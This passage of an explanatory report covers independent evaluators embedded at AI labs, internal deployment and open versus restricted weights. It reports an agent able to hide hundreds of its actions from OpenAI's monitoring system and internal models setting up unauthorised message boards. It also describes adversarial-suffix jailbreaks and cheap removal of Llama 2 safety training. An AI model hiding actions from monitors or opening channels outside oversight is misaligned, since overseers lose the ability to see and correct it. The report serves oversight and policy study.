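| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026, on monitoring of agents | Three weeks; internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
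| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people; most internal systems, but not model design or customer data | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can request other redactions |

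Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including results Transluce cannot publish. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. It also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these restrictions on Apollo and concludes that the evaluators are good but that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

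In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the evaluators' access over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators may investigate.

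Companies do have reason to be careful, because an evaluator who visits several rivals could carry secrets between them. METR tries to prevent this by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which is closed to most of its own staff (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A company could insist on such barriers and still let evaluators talk to anyone on its staff.

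Employees may be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

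The evaluators also depend on companies inviting them back. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had affected which redactions it contested. A law that required access, or funding from a common pool, would weaken that pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months.

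Despite these limits, evaluators have found flaws that no customer could have found. During their three weeks at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the company's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report on this and other flaws, and said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

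### Models that only insiders use

Before the attack on Hugging Face, some people at OpenAI knew of a similar problem. Several of its researchers told METR's team that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. The public learned this in late August, so for three months only insiders could have asked whether it was safe to keep running those models.

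Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, had warned about such internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work. They worry most about a company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. Outsiders would still judge the company by its public products and could not intervene if its internal systems were unsafe. Like Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, they also fear that a few people could gain enormous power unnoticed. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies apply their safety policies to internal use and share information about it with selected government bodies.

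Once a model is on sale, millions of people notice its faults and complain. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use produces no such public signals, although companies may give internal systems more privileges than public versions.

Internal testing also protects the public, since a company can find a fault before it reaches millions of users. No one has shown that the scenario Stix and colleagues fear most is under way. METR had to visit Anthropic to reach its November findings. McCandlish summarised them as showing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although development might accelerate further.

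### Restricted access or open weights

Publishing weights gives every researcher the same access as a company's partners, with no need for permission. Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of nonsense characters that made a model answer harmful questions. Because they had the weights, they could calculate which change to a string would help most. Many of the strings also worked on closed models. Up to 88 per cent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only 2 per cent against Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers of closed models thus learned of a weakness in their products from research on open ones. In an older example of the same benefit, an outsider found a flaw in the Clipper chip after invited experts had approved its cipher.

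An attacker could have done the same calculation. People who have the weights can also remove safeguards instead of working around them. Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid most of the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A developer that keeps the weights private can fix a flaw, close a criminal's account and give defenders a head start, but it can no longer do any of this after publishing them.

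These arguments favour different policies for different models. Most academic work on how models reason or fail can use open models that trail the frontier by a few months. For a model with new and dangerous abilities, supervised access for independent evaluators is safer than publication, but only if they can choose their questions and report unfavourable results. Without such evaluators, outsiders can only guess at the danger, as engineers had to with the cryptographic findings withheld in December 2026.

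Nobody knows how many attacks restricted access has prevented, or how many flaws outsiders would have found in the models they could not study. Companies also do not routinely publish simpler figures, such as how long they used a model before announcing it, how many papers they held back, or how often they refused a researcher's request. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested from OpenAI and what OpenAI refused.
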